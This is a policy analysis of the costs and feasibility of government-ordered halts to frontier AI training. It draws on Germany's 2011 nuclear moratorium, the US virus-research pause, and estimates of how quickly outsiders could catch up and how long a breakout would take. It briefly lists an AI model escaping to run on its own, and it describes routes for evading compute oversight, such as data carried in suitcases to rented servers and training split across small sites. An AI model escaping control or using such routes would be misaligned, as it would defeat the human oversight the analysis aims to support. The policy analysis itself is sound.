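In October 2010 the German parliament voted to let the country's nuclear reactors run for longer. Five months later, an earthquake and tsunami caused the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. On 14 March 2011, three days after the accident began, Chancellor Angela Merkel's government announced a moratorium under which Germany's seven oldest reactors would shut for three months while experts reviewed the safety of all its plants.

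The companies obeyed quickly. On 16 March, the federal environment ministry asked the states to order the shutdowns under a clause in nuclear law about suspected danger (Lang and Lang 2016, *EnBW*). Baden-Württemberg sent its order to the power company EnBW the same day, and EnBW took its two reactors offline on 16 and 17 March. Hesse ordered RWE to stop its two Biblis reactors on 18 March. RWE shut Biblis A immediately, even though it thought the government had no legal grounds (World Nuclear News, *Court rules Biblis closure unlawful*). Biblis B was already off for maintenance.

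EnBW later claimed €261 million for the period until 6 August, or about €13 million a week for two reactors. Leaving a $40 billion training cluster idle would cost roughly ten times as much a week.

RWE's timing was luckier. The Hesse parliament's inquiry report, *Bericht des Untersuchungsausschusses 19/1* (Hessischer Landtag, 2016), records that the maintenance at Biblis B was due to last until 22 May, so the order kept that reactor off for only about four extra weeks. A conditional halt could also cost less if it began when licensees were between training runs.

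RWE sued on 1 April 2011, and in February 2013 Hesse's highest administrative court ruled the Biblis orders unlawful for two independent reasons. First, the state ministry had not given RWE a proper hearing. The ministry had claimed in the orders that a hearing was unnecessary because RWE already knew what they would contain and had commented in the media. Second, the legal conditions for a shutdown had not been met, the ministry had not properly used its own judgement, and three months' closure was disproportionate. In December 2013 a federal court rejected the state's appeal because of the missing hearing, without considering the second reason.

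An AI licence could easily avoid the first problem by allowing an immediate halt and guaranteeing a hearing within a week. The second would be harder to avoid. The states had ordered the shutdowns without independent advice on the plants' safety, as World Nuclear News' *German nuclear shutdown unlawful* points out. In EnBW's case, the judges thought that the accident in Japan and the age of the reactors did not establish a specific danger in Germany. If one AI licensee had an accident and the regulator halted all three, the other two could make the same objection. To prevent this, the law or the permits would have to make a serious accident at one licensee sufficient grounds for stopping the others.

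### What the German companies recovered

RWE sued Hesse and the federal government in August 2014 for about €235 million in damages. DW's *EnBW loses nuclear damages case* reported in 2016 that RWE was thought to have a fair chance of a settlement because it had challenged the shutdown orders promptly.

The companies that had obeyed without suing did worse. In April 2011, EnBW said it doubted the moratorium was legal but would not go to court. Five years later, a court in Bonn dismissed its claim for compensation because it had not sued. German law generally does not let a company obey an unlawful order and ask for money afterwards. The judges added that a lawsuit would have suspended the order, so EnBW could have kept its reactors running and avoided the loss. A court in Hanover rejected a €384 million claim by another operator, E.ON, on similar grounds, according to the news report *Court*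 (2016).

A rule that requires licensees to sue to protect their damages claims, and suspends the order when they do, would be terrible for an AI halt. Licensees' lawyers would advise them to sue on the first day, and the halt would be suspended. RWE left its Biblis A nuclear reactor switched off even after it sued, but public anger about nuclear power was intense. An AI statute should keep the order in force during a lawsuit and allow licensees that obey it to claim damages later.

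In August 2011 a new law permanently closed the seven reactors and an eighth that had been out of service for years, and set 2022 as the end of nuclear power in Germany. In 2016 the Constitutional Court upheld most of the law but said that the companies deserved compensation for two kinds of loss. The government settled with them in March 2021 for about €2.4 billion (Amelang 2021, *Germany agrees to pay energy companies over 2 billion euros*). The next table uses the ministries' summary (Bundesumweltministerium, *Wesentliche Ergebnisse der Gespräche mit den EVU*).

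| Company | For electricity it could no longer generate | For investments that became worthless |
|---|---|---|
| Vattenfall | €1,425 million | None |
| RWE | €860 million | €20 million |
| EnBW | None | €80 million |
| E.ON | None | €42.5 million |

None of this money was for the three-month moratorium. The companies had made the investments in the last column between 28 October 2010 and 16 March 2011, when they could reasonably rely on the longer operating lives parliament had just given their reactors. The much larger payments were for fixed amounts of electricity that German law had allotted to particular reactors. A licence that promised an AI developer a fixed amount of training compute could create a similar claim. A permit that lasted only until the next renewal date would give the developer much less to claim for.

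American law is also less likely to require compensation for a temporary stop than for a permanent one. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe, imposed while officials wrote a plan, did not automatically entitle landowners to compensation. A licensee could argue that its circumstances were different, but it would probably struggle to win much for a halt of a few months.

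### Political embarrassment

Officials in Hesse worried about blame before they issued the Biblis orders. According to the state parliament's inquiry, the draft said that Hesse was acting at the federal ministry's request. On 17 March the head of the state premier's office suggested changing this to "on the basis of the ministry's letter", which made the federal role clearer. The premier, Volker Bouffier, testified that he agreed because he wanted to show that the idea had not come from Hesse.

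After the state lost in court, the opposition demanded consequences for the minister who had been in charge, and the governing parties blamed the federal government. The parliament's inquiry took two years. Schmitt, Gremmels and other opposition members also asked what the lawsuits had cost. The answer, in *Gerichts- und Anwaltskosten aus den Biblis-Urteilen*, was that the state had paid its lawyers €1,091 for advice on the two days when it was preparing the orders, and expected to pay about €3 million in court and lawyers' fees for losing.

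The officials were in trouble for how they had stopped the reactors, and hardly at all for having allowed them to run. An AI regulator might have to answer for both. If it had licensed only three developers, each approval would have been a prominent decision, and stopping a developer might look like admitting that the approval was wrong. A permit that set out the conditions for a halt would help, because officials could say that the licensee had met a condition everyone knew about.

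### The pause on virus research

In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for some gain-of-function research, in which scientists give viruses new abilities, often to learn how they might evolve. The pause covered experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. The National Institutes of Health, which funds much of America's medical research, said in *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014) that the decision followed several safety lapses at federal laboratories. The government also asked scientists with other funding to stop such experiments voluntarily, as BioWorld's *Regulatory front* (2014) reported.

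NIH first identified 18 projects that might be affected and asked the scientists in charge to check, according to HHS, its parent department. The number rose to 21, but NIH later let ten continue, so three MERS projects and eight influenza projects remained stopped. The policy also excluded most work on naturally occurring viruses, and the head of a funding agency could exempt research urgently needed for public health or national security.

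The pause had no fixed end date. Under the policy HHS published, it would last until the government had finished a broad review and adopted new rules. NIH (2017) announced its end on 19 December 2017, after 38 months. By then HHS had a framework for deciding whether to fund the riskiest experiments (Congressional Research Service, 2022). An AI halt of the same length would use up almost two-thirds of a cluster's five-year life. Even if the owner of the $40 billion cluster recovered 70 percent of the value of that time by serving customers, it would lose about $7.6 billion.

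The government withheld grants instead of revoking permits, so scientists had much less to sue over than RWE did. It could not stop frontier developers by withholding grants, because they pay for their own training.

Exemptions made the pause less harmful to science but caused embarrassment later. U.S. Right to Know, an advocacy group critical of NIH, describes in *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* how an informal committee advised on which proposals the pause covered. NIH decided that the pause did not cover some coronavirus experiments involving a laboratory in Wuhan. Some of the resulting hybrid viruses made mice with human genes sicker, and critics accused officials of misleading Congress about the work. Officials in charge of an AI halt might remember this and refuse even sensible exemptions, such as training a model to fix a security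 flaw.

### Keeping researchers together

A licensee would keep its chips during a halt, but its researchers might take other jobs. Paying the researchers to stay would be fairly cheap. If a licensee had 1,000 researchers who each cost $1 million a year, it would spend about $19 million a week on them. That is less than half of what it would lose each week on the illustrative cluster, even if it used the cluster to serve customers.

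The researchers would also need something useful to do. HHS describes two virus projects funded by 2013 grants that allowed the government to add conditions. When the pause stopped the experiments, the money went to other work under the same grants. Similarly, Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that during its delay Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference to alignment and security, and that several of its most senior capability researchers were about to follow.

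A licensee that stops training alone may lose employees to competitors that continue. If all the licensees stopped together, none of them could offer training work, so fewer employees would leave.

### How investors took Anthropic's delay

Anthropic's shares had briefly fallen below their $83 listing price in the week before it announced its delay. On the day of the announcement, 30 November 2026, they were up about 8 percent at $98.85 in early trading, according to Parekh, and closed almost 16 percent higher. Investors bought the shares even though the company might extend the delay, as HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* noted.

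Investors may have thought that better security made an expensive accident less likely, or that the laws Amodei proposed the same day would benefit Anthropic. One day's trading in a newly listed company is not enough to distinguish these explanations from ordinary volatility. At most, it suggests that investors don't automatically punish a developer for delaying a training run.

Investors reacted differently to a reported delay at Oracle in December 2025. Bloomberg reported that Oracle had postponed some data centres for OpenAI from 2027 to 2028 because it was short of workers and materials. cash.ch's *Oracle verschiebt Termine für KI-Projekt* says that Oracle's shares fell by almost 5 percent, and that Nvidia and three other chip companies lost between 3 and 6 percent. Oracle denied the report, and its shares partly recovered, according to ServerNews' *Oracle опровергла сообщения о задержке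 строительства ИИ ЦОД для OpenAI*. Investors were already worried about Oracle's borrowing, which probably made the fall worse.

If a government ordered a halt for an unknown period, a developer would have much less control than Anthropic had, and the halt might alarm investors as the Oracle report did. The fall in chip companies' shares suggests that other companies would lose money too, so the regulator should expect complaints from the licensees' suppliers as well as the licensees.

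### Stopping a banned programme

A developer caught training in breach of a ban could not demand compensation for its idle chips, and no official would have to defend granting it a permit. But the government would first have to find the programme, and the developer could make progress until then. A government that licenses some developers also has to search for unlicensed training, so it may face both the expense of that search and the difficulties of stopping its licensees.

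But a ban avoids compensation claims only for programmes that start after it. Today's frontier developers bought their chips when training was lawful, and they would want compensation if a government prohibited it. Power companies have asked for large sums in similar circumstances. In 2021 the German government agreed to pay RWE €2.6 billion for closing its lignite (brown coal) plants, but the European Union did not approve the agreement under its state aid rules until November 2025, according to Energie-Chronik's *Agreement on ending lignite-fired power generation can finally come into force* (2025).

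RWE also demanded €1.4 billion from the Netherlands over a law banning coal power from 2030. SOMO's *Energy giant RWE withdraws billion-euro claim against the Netherlands* explains that the company brought the claim under a treaty that protects foreign energy investors, and withdrew it after a German court ruled that EU law did not allow this kind of arbitration. A foreign investor in an AI developer might find another treaty that allows a similar claim.

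A ban imposed now would carry a large one-time cost. Licensing postpones that cost, but licensees will probably buy more chips in the meantime, so closing their programmes permanently in 2030 could cost much more than prohibiting them in 2027.

### Licence terms that would lower the bill

A licence could require the developer to give up any claim to compensation for a halt. Germany's settlement with its nuclear power companies shows what such a waiver might contain. Under the contract, Bundesumweltministerium's *Öffentlich-rechtlicher Vertrag* (2021), the companies dropped all their lawsuits about the nuclear phase-out, including an international arbitration case brought by the Swedish company Vattenfall. A company that sued again would have to repay its compensation with interest.

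The German government got this waiver only after ten years of litigation and a payment of €2.4 billion. A government that asks for a waiver before it grants a licence should get it for much less money, especially if twelve developers are competing for three licences. This is an advantage of a closed tier, because developers that are free to train without a licence have no reason to sign a waiver.

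American courts might not enforce every waiver. In 1984 the Supreme Court ruled against the chemical company Monsanto, which had submitted secret data to get its pesticides approved and then objected when the government wanted to disclose some of it. The Court reasoned that Monsanto had known the conditions when it applied. But in 2015 the Court refused to apply this reasoning to raisin growers who had to give up part of their crop, because it did not consider selling raisins a special favour from the government. Developers would no doubt argue that training a model isn't one either. A waiver limited to, say, 12 months of halts would be more likely to be enforced than one that let the regulator close a company forever without paying.

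A waiver also disadvantages everyone outside the government, because officials who pay nothing for a mistaken halt have less reason to be careful about ordering one.

Licensees could instead pay in advance into a fund that covers some of the loss. If the illustrative cluster serves customers during a six-month halt, the remaining loss is 3 percent of the cluster's price, or $1.2 billion. The regulator could collect that amount when the licensee buys the chips. The fund should not pay a licensee whose carelessness caused the halt, since that would reward carelessness.

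The money to wind up a programme has to be set aside before it is needed. The THTR-300, a German reactor, ran only from 1985 to 1989, but decades later its operator was still arguing about who should pay to decommission it. A court rejected the operator's demand that the federal and state governments finance the rest of the work (Landgericht Düsseldorf, 2024).

Unlike ordinary insurance, in which most members pay in while a few make claims, the fund would face claims from every licensee at once in a general halt. A fund for three such clusters would therefore need the full $3.6 billion. In return, the officials deciding whether to order a halt would know that taxpayers would not have to compensate the licensees for at least the first six months.

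A fixed end date would also reduce costs, because licensees could plan their staffing and rent out their chips for a known period. But Finke warns that developers confident that the limits will not be renewed could spend the time preparing for a bigger effort afterwards. The regulator could leave the end date open and still give licensees some certainty by making weekly payments from the fund until the halt ended or the money ran out.

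## Whether outsiders would catch up during a halt

Once an order has stopped every licensee, only outsiders are still training. If they pass the level at which the licensees stopped, the halt will only have changed who builds a dangerous model. How soon that could happen depends on how far behind the outsiders start and what limits their progress.

A lawful developer below the licensed tier must keep its training runs under a compute limit, and officials know who it is and can lower that limit. A developer in a country that never joined the scheme has no legal limit and can use as many chips as it can buy or rent. A secret project can use only the chips it can hide, but nobody can order it to stop until somebody finds it.

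Licensing only a few developers also creates strong outsiders. If the United States licensed three of its five frontier developers, the other two would already have frontier staff, methods and chips. For the first year or two, the compute limit would be almost the only thing holding them back.

### How far behind outsiders were in 2026

Most of the evidence concerns Chinese models and open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The two groups overlap because Chinese companies publish many of the best open-weight models. Testers usually measure how far a model lags behind the leaders by finding an older leading model that performs about as well and counting the months between the two releases.

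The figures below come from the research group Epoch AI and its later summary, *Open-weight models*; CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre; the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*; and 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*.

| Measured by | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May | Open-weight and closed models, many tests | 4 months |
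| CAISI, May | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models, five subjects | 8 months |
| AISI, July | Open-weight and closed models, cyberattacks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October | Open-weight and closed models, cyberattacks | 6 to 7 months |
| 80,000 Hours, autumn | Chinese and US models, dozens of tests | 6.5 months |

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. DeepSeek's own results put its V4 Pro model only about two months behind, but CAISI also used tests that DeepSeek could not have seen. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests indicate.

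Kimi K3, released in July, shows how misleading a single test can be. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model, from the Chinese company Moonshot, beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at one kind of coding. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind the best American models at hacking. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while they completed 28.5.

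According to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence found in October that the best Chinese models were 3 percent behind on LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles. The gap in scores doesn't measure how many months of work it would take to catch up. By late November, however, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* estimated that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months as the United States restricted chip rentals and American companies made their models harder to copy.

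A reasonable estimate is that outsiders are about six months behind the licensees, with a range of four to nine months. These comparisons mostly use released models, so outsiders may be further behind the licensees' unreleased ones. But a model that is months behind can still be dangerous. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 per attack.

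### How long a compute limit holds

Suppose the last model before the halt took C FLOP to train, the law limits outsiders to C/k FLOP, and better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of g every year. If k is 100, outsiders may use a hundredth as much compute as that last model took. After t years, C/k FLOP can achieve what took g^t × C/k FLOP when the halt began. Outsiders match the halted frontier when g^t × C/k = C, which gives t = ln k / ln g.

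| Outsiders' limit | g = 3 | g = 6 | g = 16 | g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth (k = 10) | 2.1 years | 1.3 years | 0.8 years | 0.6 years |
| A hundredth (k = 100) | 4.2 years | 2.6 years | 1.7 years | 1.1 years |
| A thousandth (k = 1,000) | 6.3 years | 3.9 years | 2.5 years | 1.7 years |

Making the limit ten times stricter adds about two years if g is 3 but only ten months if g is 16. The calculation assumes that outsiders begin with methods as good as the licensees'. If their methods are a year behind, they need roughly another year.

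Regulators can gain more time by lowering the limit during the halt. If they divide it by r every year, the time becomes ln k / (ln g − ln r), as long as r is less than g. With k at 100 and g at 3, halving the limit each year extends the time from 4.2 years to 11.4. With g at 16, it extends the time from 1.7 years to only 2.2. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest lowering the limit whenever a model reaches a given score with less compute than any earlier one. They would let regulators do this quickly, as the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission do without a full parliamentary vote. Eventually, though, the limit would fall to what a few chips in an office could do, and inspectors could no longer enforce it.

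Developers in a non-member state would catch up sooner because they could keep adding chips as well as improving their methods. 80,000 Hours reports that the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, and that researchers would expect this alone to put China about 13 months behind. Closing a 16-fold gap in 13 months means improving about 13-fold a year. Frontier training compute has tended to grow four- or fivefold a year, so better methods would have to supply the remaining factor of about 3. If a treaty froze Chinese training runs at a sixteenth of the American level, closing the same gap through better methods alone would take about 2.5 years. These figures assume that the size of a country's largest training run is proportional to its total computing power, which is only roughly true.

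### Why estimates of efficiency differ

The estimates that Barnett cites, from 3 to 60, partly measure different things. The low ones tend to come from studies of how much compute a model needs to reach a given accuracy at predicting text, and the high ones from comparing recent models' scores on tests of coding, mathematics and reasoning. Those scores also reflect reinforcement learning and better training data, and a company may have trained its model specifically for such tests.

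Reaching a capability for the first time is also harder than reproducing it, because the second developer knows it is possible and can often learn from the first developer's model. During a halt, outsiders would therefore progress more slowly once they had caught up and had to discover new capabilities themselves.

Comparing just two models can give an extreme estimate of g, as Epoch AI's data show. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-5, released in August 2025, and that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10^24 for Kimi K2.5, released less than six months later. The models' overall scores were 150 and 148, a difference well within the margin of error. Taken literally, an 11-fold saving in that time implies a g of about 170. That is not a reasonable forecast of how fast methods will improve, because Epoch calls its GPT-5 figure speculative, OpenAI may not have been trying to minimize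 compute, and Moonshot may have learned from other companies' models.

A model can also make up for less training by working longer on each problem. That reduces the training compute needed for a given score but increases the chips needed to run the model. Some improvements help only very large runs, so a developer confined to small ones may never benefit from them. A regulator planning a halt should probably assume that g for catching up is well above 3, but it has little basis for choosing between 6 and 16.

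### How a halt could slow outsiders

Many outsiders improve by distillation, which means asking a stronger model huge numbers of questions and training their own model to imitate its answers. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic says Alibaba exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months. The Institute for Progress, an American research organisation, estimates that distillation closes about half the gap between Chinese and American models, a similar effect to having four times as many chips. This would explain why China is about 6.5 months behind rather than 13.

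During a halt, outsiders could still copy licensees' existing models, so they might reach the frontier almost as quickly as before. They might then struggle to pass it, because licensees would produce no stronger models to imitate. Licensees could also slow outsiders' catching up by making their models harder to copy, as Anthropic did in October.

Outsiders would get less help from the frontier in other ways too. A halt would stop the large experiments through which developers discover some efficiencies. Developers also use the best available AI to speed up their research, and that help would stop improving if the best model stayed the same for a year. If k is 100, lowering g from 6 to 3 would extend the catch-up time from 2.6 to 4.2 years.

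But researchers who leave halted companies may take their knowledge to outsiders, and methods that licensees develop on small models during the halt may leak. A halt that allows unlimited small-scale research could therefore leave g unchanged or even raise it. Outsiders would benefit least if researchers stayed at the licensees and did no efficiency work, but this would be one of the hardest conditions to inspect.

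### Breakout time

Arms control experts use "breakout time" for the time a country would need to build a forbidden weapon if it stopped obeying an agreement. The 2015 agreement with Iran aimed to keep the country at least a year away from having enough enriched uranium for one bomb. For AI, breakout time is how long a cheater would need to get from permitted capabilities to a forbidden one. A halt is secure only if breakout time is longer than the time it takes to detect the cheating plus the time governments need to respond.

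Suppose training a forbidden model would take 5 × 10^26 FLOP with today's methods, the amount Epoch AI speculatively estimates for xAI's Grok 4. A halted licensee with 100,000 chips, each performing 5 × 10^14 operations a second, could train it from scratch in about four months. If the licensee had finished 80 percent of the run before the halt, it would need a little over three weeks. A secret project with 10,000 such chips would need about 38 months. The greatest danger at the start of a halt is therefore that a licensee cheats.

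The secret project's breakout time shrinks as methods improve.

| When the secret project starts training | g = 3 | g = 6 | g = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start of the halt | 38 months | 38 months | 38 months |
| After one year | 13 months | 6 months | 2.4 months |
| After two years | 4 months | 1 month | 5 days |

If governments need six months to find and stop such a project, the halt is secure against it for about 20 months when g is 3 and 8 months when g is 16. If they need one month, those periods double to about 40 and 16 months. The figures exclude the time to hire staff and prepare data, but a patient cheater could do both before it started training.

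A secret project could also be much smaller than 10,000 chips. According to 80,000 Hours, four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in 2025 with suitcases that each held 15 hard drives of training data, to use about 300 rented servers. If every server had eight chips of the kind assumed above, the cluster could have done all of Kimi K2.5's training in about two months. Inspectors watching for large data transfers over the internet would have missed the delivery.

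A good AI model can help its owner build a better one, whereas having half the uranium for a bomb doesn't make the other half easier to enrich. The more capable the permitted models are, the faster a cheater can go on to develop a dangerous one. A treaty could lengthen breakout time by requiring developers to destroy their strongest existing models, but other governments couldn't be sure that no copies remained.

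### How governments could lose the ability to stop

In *The Closing Window* (August 2026), Barnett considers this problem over a longer period. He imagines that major governments eventually decide AI development has become too dangerous. He identifies 15 developments that could by then have made stopping it impossible, and judges how easily governments could reverse each one.

| How reversible | Developments |
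|---|---|
| Almost impossible | More efficient methods; new kinds of AI; a dangerous model's creation, its release, or its escape to run on its own |
| Difficult | Untracked existing chips; untracked new chips; training spread over many small sites; failed limits on research; public dependence on AI; a less favourable balance between countries |
| Reversible | Defeated chip monitoring; AI companies' political influence; states refusing inspections; weak enforcement |

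These developments also make one another worse. As methods improve, fewer untracked chips are enough for a dangerous run. If developers learn to train one model across many small sites, a cheater can combine clusters that are each too small to need monitoring.

A small licensed tier would help mainly with the problems in the last row of the table. For example, it would make chips easier to monitor, although it might increase the companies' political influence. It would do little to prevent the development of better methods, which can come from anyone. Licensing could even lead a developer to create a dangerous model, a step Barnett considers almost irreversible even if the developer never releases the model.

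He recommends acting early because nobody can identify the point of no return in advance. The argument is persuasive for cheap measures such as tracking chips, but he gives no deadline for governments to act and doesn't estimate how likely any of the 15 developments is. He also wants small buyers to use chips remotely through cloud companies rather than own them. The Malaysian case shows this would work only if the cloud companies checked who their customers were and what they were training.

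Few researchers can advance the frontier, so Barnett thinks a government would struggle to recruit many of them for a secret project without anybody noticing. Inspectors would lose this way of detecting a secret project if AI systems could do the research themselves.

### Which halts depend on outsiders

The number of licensees may matter more or less than the control of outsiders, depending on how long the halt lasts and whether China takes part. The second column below uses the lags measured in 2026. The third assumes outsiders are limited to 1% of the frontier's training compute.

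| Length of halt | China outside the scheme | China inside, other outsiders limited |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4 months | Number of licensees | Number of licensees |
| 4 to 9 months | Increasingly, control of outsiders | Number of licensees |
| 9 months to 2 years | Control of outsiders | Both |
| More than 2 years | Control of outsiders | Control of outsiders and research |

In a halt of up to about four months, such as an emergency pause of a few weeks, outsiders have too little time to catch up. The greatest danger is that a licensee secretly finishes its training run, so having fewer licensees to order to stop and inspect could make a real difference.

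If China stayed outside the halt, its developers could match the halted American models in roughly four to nine months. The United States could delay them by restricting chip rentals and distillation, and Chinese developers are vulnerable to this. 80,000 Hours expects American chips to supply about two-thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of next year, and Reuters reported, according to Tom's Hardware, that Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, had already postponed releases for lack of chips. But Chinese developers would catch up just as fast whether American officials had to stop three companies or twelve.

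If China joined the halt, the remaining non-members would be much weaker, and the halting countries could probably tolerate them for a while, as the nuclear powers tolerated France's tests during their moratorium. The main threats in the first two years would be a cheating licensee or a secret project with tens of thousands of chips. After that, even a strict compute limit might fail if g was high, and a halt would depend on controlling research and finding hidden chips.

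Governments could reduce the uncertainty by testing outsiders' best models throughout a halt and adjusting the halt's length or the compute limit in response. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 seven days after its release. A secret project would not release its model, so the tests would miss it.
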